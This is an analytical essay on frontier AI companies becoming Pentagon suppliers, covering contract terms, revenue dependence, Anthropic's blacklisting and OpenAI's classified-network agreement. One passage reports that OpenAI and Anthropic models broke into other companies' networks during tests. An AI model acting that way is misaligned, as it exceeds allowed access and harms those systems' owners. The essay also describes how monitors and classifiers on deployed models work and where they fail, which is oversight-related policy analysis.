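# Frontier AI companies as defense contractors and what wartime would do to their politics of safety

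## Why AI companies sell to the military and what that could do to safety politics

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest, and all four once avoided most military work. In 2024 and 2025 they loosened or dropped their limits and began offering models to the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The same companies take part in the political debate over AI safety, which concerns whether the law should make developers publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits, and which uses of their models the companies should refuse to allow. Having military customers could change how the companies act in that debate, and there are serious reasons to expect a change in either direction.

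OpenAI removed the ban on military use from its usage policy (the terms on what a customer may not do with a model) in January 2024. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies, and Anthropic offered its Claude models to defense and intelligence users through the data-analytics company Palantir. Google withdrew its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Money was one motive. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, described firms under pressure to show returns on AI costs that already ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, while the Pentagon had a budget of almost $1 trillion. Defense work was also a way to gain standing with a business-friendly administration that was about to take office, with hawkish technology investors around it. Rivalry with China gave the companies a public justification, which some executives probably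 also believed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". Resistance from employees had also weakened, which Hays attributed partly to layoffs across the industry.

### How a model reaches a military user

The simplest way for an AI company to sell to the military is through a contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each signed one in July 2025, as Toh and Ayoub (2026) note in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York.

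To run on a military network, even a model under contract must be hosted on computers that the government has accredited for sensitive data. Few companies own such computers, but cloud providers do, and they can sell a model as part of their own service. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, spent years on specialized infrastructure before its Azure cloud won approval to offer OpenAI's models to defense agencies for less sensitive information, according to Hays. Amazon, Anthropic's largest backer, was already perhaps the Pentagon's biggest cloud supplier.

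A prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract for a system and hires others to supply parts of it, can also build a model into its own product. Claude reached classified work this way. In November 2024, Palantir placed it inside its AIP software, on Amazon's cloud, in an environment with one of the strictest security accreditations the Pentagon gives. The Washington Examiner reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* that by March 2026 the military was using Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven gathers intelligence feeds and helps commanders choose targets. Smaller firms build on models too. Toh and Ayoub describe a plan by the software company Applied Intuition to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. The military can use Llama without an intermediary,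 because Meta publishes its parameters and anyone can run it on their own machines.

Whether an AI company sells to the military directly or through partners affects what it controls and what outsiders can see. Where Claude ran on partners' platforms, it was the partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Payments can also pass through partners, so the value of a company's own Pentagon contract may understate how much of its business depends on the military.

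### Where a safety limit can sit

A company can limit what people do with a model through training, monitoring or contract. Training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Monitoring uses separate programs, often classifiers that score how dangerous each request is, to raise an alarm or block an answer. A contract can bind the customer to a usage policy, which prohibits certain uses without changing the model itself.

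A company controls all of these on its own commercial service, but it may control very little on a classified network. The fullest public account of the difference comes from a lawsuit. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, the government cut the company off, and Anthropic sued. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the safeguards worked on Claude Gov, the version for national security users.

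Anthropic trains Claude Gov, so it decides what the model will tend to decline. Once delivered, the model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behavior, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving it. A monitor on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read, and it cannot interrupt the model. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and did not see what the military asked Claude to do. Its two red lines, the uses it said it would not allow, therefore depended on the military keeping its word. In May 2026, Anthropic's lawyer told appeals judges that building the ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model was not currently possible, Courthouse News reported.

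OpenAI, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), described a different division of control. Its models stay in the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates its own safety stack (the trained refusals and classifiers around a deployed model), and OpenAI staff with security clearances follow the work. In return, the contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", a phrase the Pentagon now pushes its AI suppliers to accept. The contract limits surveillance and autonomous weapons largely by citing existing law and policy. OpenAI argued that this arrangement protects its red lines better than a usage policy does. It may be right about monitoring, since it kept a power to monitor that Anthropic lacked. But OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract, and outsiders cannot check how the safety stack performs on classified work.

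### The dependence argument

A company that relies on military customers may become quieter about safety regulation and contested uses of its models. This dependence argument has a precedent in resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik developed in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) to explain how outsiders constrain what organizations do.

They took their notion of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who treated it as a property of a relationship. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B:

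P(B over A) = D(A on B)

A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something that B controls, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, teach a version in which three factors determine a firm's dependence on another organization. The first is importance, meaning the share of the firm's purchases or sales that goes through the relationship and whether the firm could keep operating without it. The second is discretion, meaning how freely the other organization can give or withhold the resource. An electric company supplies something vital but cannot refuse to sell it, so it has little power over its customers. The third is the lack of alternatives.

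A frontier AI company looks fairly safe in terms of alternatives, since it sells to consumers and businesses all over the world. The Pentagon has the advantage in discretion, because it may choose whatever supplier it likes. Importance is harder to judge. The share of a company's revenue that comes from military contracts is a poor measure of what it stands to lose, because a government can also threaten its revenue from other customers. When the Trump administration ordered agencies to drop Claude and defense contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, the company risked losing billions in revenue, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

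The Pentagon also depends on AI companies, and whichever side needs the other less has the advantage. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (Defense One, 2026) estimated that the military would need three months or longer to regain a comparable tool on its classified networks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. Hegseth was pointing to what Emerson calls alternatives, and each additional supplier on classified networks strengthens his argument.

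Pfeffer and Salancik tested the theory on defense contractors, among others. They looked at how firms replied to women seeking jobs when the law required affirmative action, and found that positive replies correlated strongly with dependence on the government. Later reviews are more reserved about the theory as a whole. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, pointed out that the analyses of mergers and shared directors in Pfeffer and Salancik's book used industry-level data, which may be a poor guide to individual firms. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed work citing the book in 29 journals and judged the vast majority of citations ceremonial. They also found its specific hypotheses largely supported, but these mostly concerned mergers, alliances, boards and the replacement of executives, which are quite different from a firm's decision to keep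 quiet about a bill.

The argument also depends on the customer wanting silence about safety law. Contractors hired women because the government asked them to, but the Pentagon, as a buyer, has no obvious stake in whether a state makes developers publish safety plans. The President it answers to has taken a side, however. Toh and Ayoub note that Trump repealed an order requiring AI companies to disclose safety test results and tried to stop states from regulating AI. An AI company must also satisfy employees, civilian customers and state legislatures, whose demands can conflict with the President's. Wry and colleagues regard such conflicting outside demands as the most distinctive and most neglected part of the theory.

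### The procurement argument

The same theory supports a more hopeful expectation. Pfeffer and Salancik saw an organization as a shifting set of coalitions, in which most influence goes to the people who bring in resources the organization needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. In one of Jaquette's examples, the official in charge of enrollment gains influence as public universities come to rely on tuition. In another, science and engineering faculty had more influence than their colleagues at a university that depended on federal research money.

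According to the procurement argument, executives would find it harder to overrule safety staff if a large contract depended on evidence that a model behaves reliably, because safety staff are best placed to produce that evidence. These are the employees who test models, train them to behave as intended or set limits on their use. Once the company had paid for the tests, it could run its civilian models through them at little extra cost.

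Conditions on government purchasing have changed firms before. In 1941 the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a mass demonstration in Washington that would have disrupted the defense effort, and President Roosevelt responded by barring discrimination by federal contractors. The economist Jonathan Leonard, who traces affirmative action to that order, studied nearly 10,000 establishments and found that the policy generally raised minority employment in the late 1970s, in both skilled white-collar and unskilled jobs. Research on the years around 1970 had found it mostly ineffective in skilled work, so those gains took decades to appear. The parallel is imperfect because a hiring rule covers a contractor's ordinary workforce, while a testing requirement may apply only to a separate government model.

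The Pentagon may not ask for much evidence. OpenAI's contract cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons systems while pushing for faster purchases. The evidence also may not come from safety staff. The Pentagon and the cloud providers evaluated Claude Gov themselves, and Anthropic only responded to feedback and requests.

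Safety researchers and military officers may also disagree about what makes a model "reliable", because an officer may see a refusal as a fault when a researcher sees it as the model working properly. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took something like the officer's view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It said that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that this supported the Pentagon's finding of a security risk. The California court gave less weight to one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the agency had been using the commercial model and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A buyer who shares the appeals court's view would give more influence to the staff who make a model predictable, and possibly less to those who decide what it should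 refuse.

### What the cases can test

In debates about these companies, it is easy to confuse support for safety law, insistence on red lines and the influence of safety staff. A company shows its support for safety law in public statements and lobbying, and its insistence on red lines when a customer wants them removed. Outsiders can see the influence of safety staff mainly through budgets, departures and releases held until test results are in.

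A company can do well on one part of safety politics and badly on another. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording on lawful use but also wrote a role for its safety researchers into the agreement. The D.C. Circuit drew a similar distinction when it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting regulation. The California court, ruling on related measures, found unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In an internal memo leaked to the press, Amodei listed the company's support for regulation and its red lines as separate reasons for the government's disfavor.

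The dependence argument concerns law and red lines. If it is right, the record should show that:

- companies ask less of safety law after they take on military work, most of all where the government could cut off a large part of their revenue;
- companies give up limits when the Pentagon insists, and those with the most other customers hold out longest;
- both effects grow in wartime, when the government has more discretion over its suppliers and a refusal is harder to defend in public.

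The procurement argument concerns safety staff, so it could hold for the same company at the same time. It leads one to expect that:

- Pentagon rules and contracts demand specific test evidence from suppliers, and officials delay or reject models that lack it;
- safety staff gain money, colleagues or a say over releases once such contracts begin;
- tests and safeguards that a company first built for military customers appear in its civilian products.

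Timing alone can't show much about whether military work makes AI companies retreat from safety law. The companies took on that work in the same months that a new administration hostile to AI regulation came to power, and they also had commercial reasons to resist regulation. Since August 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman, has opposed candidates who want to slow AI deployment. Comparing companies is more informative. If a firm with hardly any military business retreats from safety law as far as one with a great deal, military business is probably not the reason.

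## The July 2025 Pentagon contracts and the size of the money

How much an AI company has to lose with the Pentagon depends partly on how much it earns there. The best public evidence of those earnings is a set of agreements the Pentagon announced on July 14, 2025, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the government may spend under it. Actual spending can be far lower. Meta, which gives its Llama models away, was not included.

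### How the Pentagon made the awards

The awards came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data and AI across the armed forces. CDAO (2025) wrote that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. The office named warfighting, intelligence and business systems as areas of work but did not specify any missions, as Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. OpenAI's own examples included analyzing data on purchasing programs and supporting cyber defense, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

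The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the awards to Anthropic, Google's public sector arm and a company called AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must be the entity xAI used. The four notices are almost identical. Each gives a value of $200 million, but the Pentagon initially committed only $1,999,998 to each company.

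All four are "prototype other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding agreements that fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern traditional contracts. OpenAI's agreement, for example, is exempt from federal cost accounting standards and needs no subcontracting plan, according to HigherGov's procurement database entry, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. Such exemptions make it easier to buy from companies with little history as defense contractors.

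A prototype can also lead to a much larger sale. In the same list as OpenAI's award, the Department of Defense reported that the Navy had awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million for wireless networks. The Navy did not seek other bids because purchasing rules make an exception for production work that follows a prototype. An AI company whose prototype does well may therefore get a chance at later contracts that its rivals cannot bid on.

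The official notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but the agreements run for two years. OpenAI's now ends in June 2027 and Anthropic's in July 2027, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*.

### What the companies agreed to do

Much more detail became public in September 2026. The Intercept had sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages covering the original agreements and later amendments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes an exchange of knowledge as well as a sale of software.

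Under the agreements, the Pentagon can brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces, partly to inform which technologies they develop and release. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and they comment on its plans for adopting AI, which gives them some influence over what it will want next. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

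Several of the tasks call for the skills of safety staff:

- In risk forecasting and "threat ideation" exercises, the companies predict what dangers their next models might bring, so that those models do not take the Pentagon by surprise.
- In tabletop exercises, engineers and policy experts from the companies play through simulated situations with Pentagon staff.
- The Pentagon can share benchmark datasets, which are standard sets of test problems, for military uses of AI.
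- OpenAI's paperwork also includes the "testing, evaluation, and refinement" of models for national security work.

The benchmarks may be the most useful of these to a safety team. The Pentagon has realistic examples of intelligence reports, and a company that has never seen any can't easily measure how often its model misreads them. The forecasts could also help, since a safety team that must brief a large customer on the next model has a reason to demand early access to it. This is roughly what we would expect if the procurement argument is right.

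But a forecast is only advice, and none of the tasks The Intercept describes would let a worrying forecast or a bad exercise delay a model. The staff who do this work gain an audience at the Pentagon, which is worth less to them than the power to delay a release at their own company. The tasks also don't have to go to safety staff, since a company could send engineers from its sales team to a tabletop exercise.

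The testing task would be the best evidence for the procurement argument if the public could read it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes one version that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon say they never put that wording into a final contract. The same heading appears in the February 27, 2026 agreement that took OpenAI's models onto classified networks. The government blacked out all the text beneath it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are meant to find dangerous errors or unwanted refusals.

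The government also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February agreement, as well as the descriptions of work it added to the contracts as the project grew. The pages on Google and xAI have no oversight section, but this is weak evidence about those companies because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

### Are the companies fit to forecast their own risks?

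Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to giving AI companies this role. She pointed out to The Intercept that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during tests. She thinks this casts doubt on whether such companies should help build guardrails for the military. She also says their risk forecasts rest on little evidence and lean toward dangers that serve their interests, such as an AI arms race. She argues that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessors should do this work.

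The break-ins show that the companies had trouble containing their models, but this does not prove that they are bad at predicting what the next ones will do. They know more about unreleased models than anyone else, which is the contracts' stated reason for consulting them. The conflict of interest is harder to answer, because a company that warns the Pentagon about its next model is warning a customer about something it hopes to sell. It has less reason to play down risks that make the model sound powerful or that a rival country might exploit, and Khlaaf thinks the companies overstate those kinds of risk.

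Whether this matters depends on who else checks the models. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, published soon after the awards, reports that when asked how the Pentagon had vetted the models, an official said it would assess risks during prototyping and declined to give details. Khlaaf argued at the time that proper testing takes much longer than the awards had allowed, and that even an experiment can do harm, because an outsider may be able to extract military data from a model trained on it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more open to experimentation, but for operational use he wanted the companies to share their test results and the government to be able to run its own tests.

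Shanahan's position allows for forecasts from the companies as long as someone else can check them. The Pentagon and cloud providers checked Claude Gov this way, but the released pages don't show similar checks of the other three companies' models. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where the government does little testing of its own, because a supplier's forecast may then be most of what it has.

Under the contracts, all four companies agreed to refine their models for areas that include "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. The phrase alone is weak evidence, since it can cover much besides weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited such weapons throughout.

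Goodfriend's point about how closely the two sides work together is better supported. The February agreement provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. Engineers who spend months helping a command may come to see its problems as their own, which could make their company reluctant to refuse military requests even if the contract earned it nothing.

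### The direct share

The simplest measure of financial dependence is the direct share, the part of a company's revenue that comes from the military:

direct share = yearly military receipts ÷ yearly revenue

A ceiling of $200 million over two years allows an average of $100 million a year. The most recent revenue figures are annualized, meaning they extend a recent pace of sales over a full year. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic reported about $81 billion as of October 31, according to a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

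| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $50 billion | $81 billion |
| Direct share at $100 million a year | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Direct share if the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million in one year | 0.40% | 0.25% |
| Direct share at $1 million a year, the spending on public record | 0.002% | 0.001% |

Anthropic's column shows what the agreement could have brought in, because the government has since cut the company off. If the Pentagon paid OpenAI $100 million a year, that would equal about 18 hours of the company's revenue.

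The result does not depend on the exact revenue figures. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $20 billion lower than previously reported (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). With the earlier figure, the share would have been 0.14% instead of 0.20%. Anthropic's actual revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). A quarter of $100 million, or $25 million, is about 0.2% of the previous quarter's revenue but 0.15% of the third quarter's, because the contract amount is fixed while revenue is growing quickly.

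The amount the Pentagon has paid is unknown. HigherGov put the total committed to OpenAI at about $2.0 million as of March 31, 2026, which is 1% of the ceiling. The only increase since the award was one dollar. But by then OpenAI had signed the agreement for classified networks, with its added work and embedded engineers, so the entry may well omit secret spending. The record for Anthropic also shows $2.0 million, but it was last updated in August 2025.

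Other sources are unlikely to fill the gap. The journalist Jack Poulson has pointed out that agreements of this type do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's spending website. He also reported that the Trump administration had begun to phase out anonymous access to the main alternative, a federal procurement database. The companies do not publish what they earn from the military through Palantir or the cloud providers, and the prices of the newer agreements for classified networks are not public.

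The Pentagon also pays AI companies outside the four agreements. US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. According to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*, it committed $3.5 million, more than the public record shows committed under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. Thirty agreements of that size, all running at once, would bring in only another 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue.

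The companies have not behaved as if they needed the government's money. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 in a deal with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI promised federal, state, local and tribal governments free licenses and half-price usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). Companies that charge so little probably want something else, such as a reputation for reliability or a place in the government's daily work that would help them sell more later.

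Those later sales could matter more to a company's politics than what it earns from the military now. For military work to bring in 5% of revenue, OpenAI would have to earn $2.5 billion a year from it and Anthropic about $4 billion. These sums are 25 and 40 times the yearly average under the ceiling, but each is less than half a percent of a Pentagon budget of almost $1 trillion. A war could make them easier to reach. An executive who expects such growth might avoid offending the Pentagon long before it comes.

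### The wider exposure

Wider exposure adds the revenue from customers who would have to drop the company if the government blacklisted it:

wider exposure = (yearly military receipts + yearly revenue from customers who would have to leave) ÷ yearly revenue

The only public evidence on its size comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its blacklisting. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it feared losing 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon if the restrictions took full effect. It expected the restrictions to reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

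"Multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, or twenty times what the Pentagon agreement could have paid in an average year. A loss of $2 billion would be about 2.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion, and a loss of $5 billion would be about 6%. The revenue at risk may be larger than the expected loss, because Anthropic thought it might keep up to half of this business. If the loss was $2 billion and came entirely from these clients, they could have been paying the company as much as $4 billion a year, or about 5% of annualized revenue. These percentages are probably too low for 2026 as a whole, because Anthropic's sales were much smaller early in the year and its revenue for the year will fall well short of $81 billion.

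Anthropic had a reason to make the figure high, since it was asking a court to lift the restrictions. The court treated the company's fears as undisputed, but the estimate has not been fully tested because a preliminary injunction suspended the measures within a month. By then, more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

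Anthropic has grown rapidly despite the dispute. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a one-month surge in its revenue run rate just after the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one form of the blacklisting. The narrower exclusion that survived in court has not stopped customers from buying Claude. It may still have cost Anthropic a lot, since growth on this scale could hide the loss of a billion dollars or two.

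Wider exposure as defined here counts only the customers who would have to leave, but others might choose to. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that the fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, and could damage the company's reputation however the lawsuits end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

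The measure also leaves out suppliers, and losing them might be the greater danger. Taken literally, Hegseth's order that defense contractors stop dealing with Anthropic covered Amazon, which supplies cloud services to the Pentagon and computing power for Claude. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. It needs that capacity to serve its civilian customers too, so a ban that reached its suppliers could threaten nearly all of its revenue.

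OpenAI has published no estimate of what a blacklisting would cost it. Each 1% of its revenue that came from defense contractors would be worth $500 million a year, five times the yearly average under its Pentagon contract's ceiling. If contractors provided 4% of revenue, its total exposure would be about 4.2%, with very little of that coming from the Pentagon itself. A blacklisting that covered only defense contractors would not require individual ChatGPT subscribers to cancel, so the larger their share of OpenAI's revenue, the smaller its exposure.

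The Pentagon pays too little to give either company much reason to keep quiet about safety law or contested uses. The threat of exclusion gives them a much stronger reason. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

A company could turn down every military contract and still face this threat if enough defense contractors used its models. Anthropic's contract created an occasion for conflict by giving the Pentagon a reason to demand new terms, which the company had to accept or refuse.

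## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to classified networks

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's new terms on February 27, 2026, the day after Anthropic publicly refused them. Just over two years earlier, its usage policy still prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. OpenAI loosened its limits in several steps, and it took the first long before the Pentagon had a contract it could threaten to cancel.

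### From the ban to the first contract

According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, the Pentagon was already using OpenAI's models in 2023, despite the company's ban on military use. At the time, the Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which had a license to OpenAI's technology.

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" from its policy without announcing the change. News of its software projects for the Pentagon came out a week later, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024). The company said it would still forbid using its models for weapons. Later that year it partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy quickly from private companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 was also central to the AI services that Microsoft and Palantir offered to defense and intelligence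 agencies on classified networks.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and other autonomous weapons, to improve systems that defend against drone attacks. The companies presented the work as defensive, but it brought OpenAI's models much closer to combat than work on office software had.

In June 2025, OpenAI gathered all its public-sector work into a program called OpenAI for Government, which it launched together with its $200 million Pentagon agreement. The uses it gave as examples were mostly administrative, such as improving how service members and their families get health care. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) also required every use to be consistent with its own usage policies, so the company still decided, at least on paper, what the military could not do with its models.

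### The agreement of February 27

OpenAI gave up most of that authority when it moved onto classified networks. It negotiated the new agreement in a few days, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, surprised many people by saying that he shared Anthropic's red lines. It then emerged that he had been negotiating his own deal, and its announcement hours later drew heavy criticism, CNN reported in a story carried by KVIA. Altman had told employees that an agreement was emerging at a company meeting on the afternoon of February 27, hours before the deal (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon just hours after Trump orders*).

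OpenAI said it had stayed off classified networks until then because its safeguards were not ready. It also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, and it asked the Pentagon to offer its rivals the same terms. It announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The restrictions in the contract excerpts it published are narrower than these red lines.

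The first clause allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", in keeping with "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". It does not name the protocols or specify who decides whether a use is lawful. According to Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the Pentagon decides first in practice, and often no one else can decide in time. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, sees who interprets the limits as the main difference between the two companies. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that it could interpret and enforce itself, whereas OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws and policies that the government interprets.

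The autonomous weapons clause prohibits the Pentagon from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only when a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy itself. A second sentence, based on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, requires rigorous testing before deployment, which limits how such weapons can be used but does not ban them. The limit on high-stakes decisions also covers only decisions for which the same authorities already require a human's approval.

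OpenAI answers that the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The excerpts give little support for this. They give a version date only for Directive 3000.09 (January 25, 2023), in the sentence on testing. "Department policy" has no date, and the years attached to the surveillance statutes are the years Congress passed them. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company had intended "all lawful use" to mean lawful at the time of signing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* replied that contract law does not usually work this way. The unpublished text may contain a clause that fixes the law as of February 2026, in which case OpenAI could settle the question by quoting it.

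### Purchased data and the March amendment

The surveillance clause drew the most criticism. The original version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", consistent with a list of existing legal authorities. The list included the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and Executive Order 12333, which governs much foreign intelligence work.

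Critics pointed to the location, web browsing and financial records that US law lets agencies buy from data brokers. In *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that using an AI model to analyze enough of this data could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* notes that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had already told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and saw no need for a warrant. If the agency does not regard such data as "private information", the original clause would not have covered it.

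OpenAI's first replies were confused. Mulligan said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze commercial data at scale, which the agency's own disclosure contradicts. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the agreement did not permit the analysis of bulk data on Americans, but could not point to the clause that ruled it out. He said that the Pentagon shared OpenAI's interpretation and that details would follow.

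The changes came on March 2. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

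This was a real improvement because the contract now mentioned the data that the first version had left out. But it is unclear how much the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the new protection. Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' data while targeting foreigners, and they treat this "incidental" collection as lawful. Tillipman argues that unless the contract defines surveillance or sets rules for incidental results, the word "intentionally" may nullify the prohibition. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts using purchased phone records, and the model produces profiles of a thousand Americans. The Pentagon could argue that it had not intentionally surveilled any of them.

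Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not count building dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson also doubted that the contract excluded the NSA, since the military would want intelligence analysis for the war with Iran. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* disclosed that Carson co-founded a political fund that supports AI safety regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic. The doubt about the NSA does not depend on Carson's motives, however, because OpenAI has published the new surveillance wording as contract text but the exclusion of the NSA only as something the Pentagon "affirmed".

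Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only releasing the contract could clear this up. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms but then told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." A copy was released in September, but its oversight section is blacked out.

### What OpenAI could enforce by itself

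OpenAI's case also rests on technical controls, which Mulligan argued are often more reliable than contract clauses. Mulligan added that the Pentagon had left OpenAI free to build its models as it liked, including what they refuse, as long as the company did not try to govern military operations through usage policies. Glover (2026) quotes this defense at length in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The defense is OpenAI's best argument, because a classifier can stop a request before anyone acts on the answer, while a contract claim comes afterwards.

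Cloud-only deployment is the safeguard OpenAI can most easily enforce alone. The models run on cloud servers and are not installed on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone. Unless OpenAI hands over a copy, nobody can put its model aboard a weapon that must work without a connection. But an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the work leading up to a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, happens in the cloud, and that mass surveillance would too because of the volume of data. Cloud-only deployment may therefore keep OpenAI's models out of the weapon itself without preventing their use in choosing targets.

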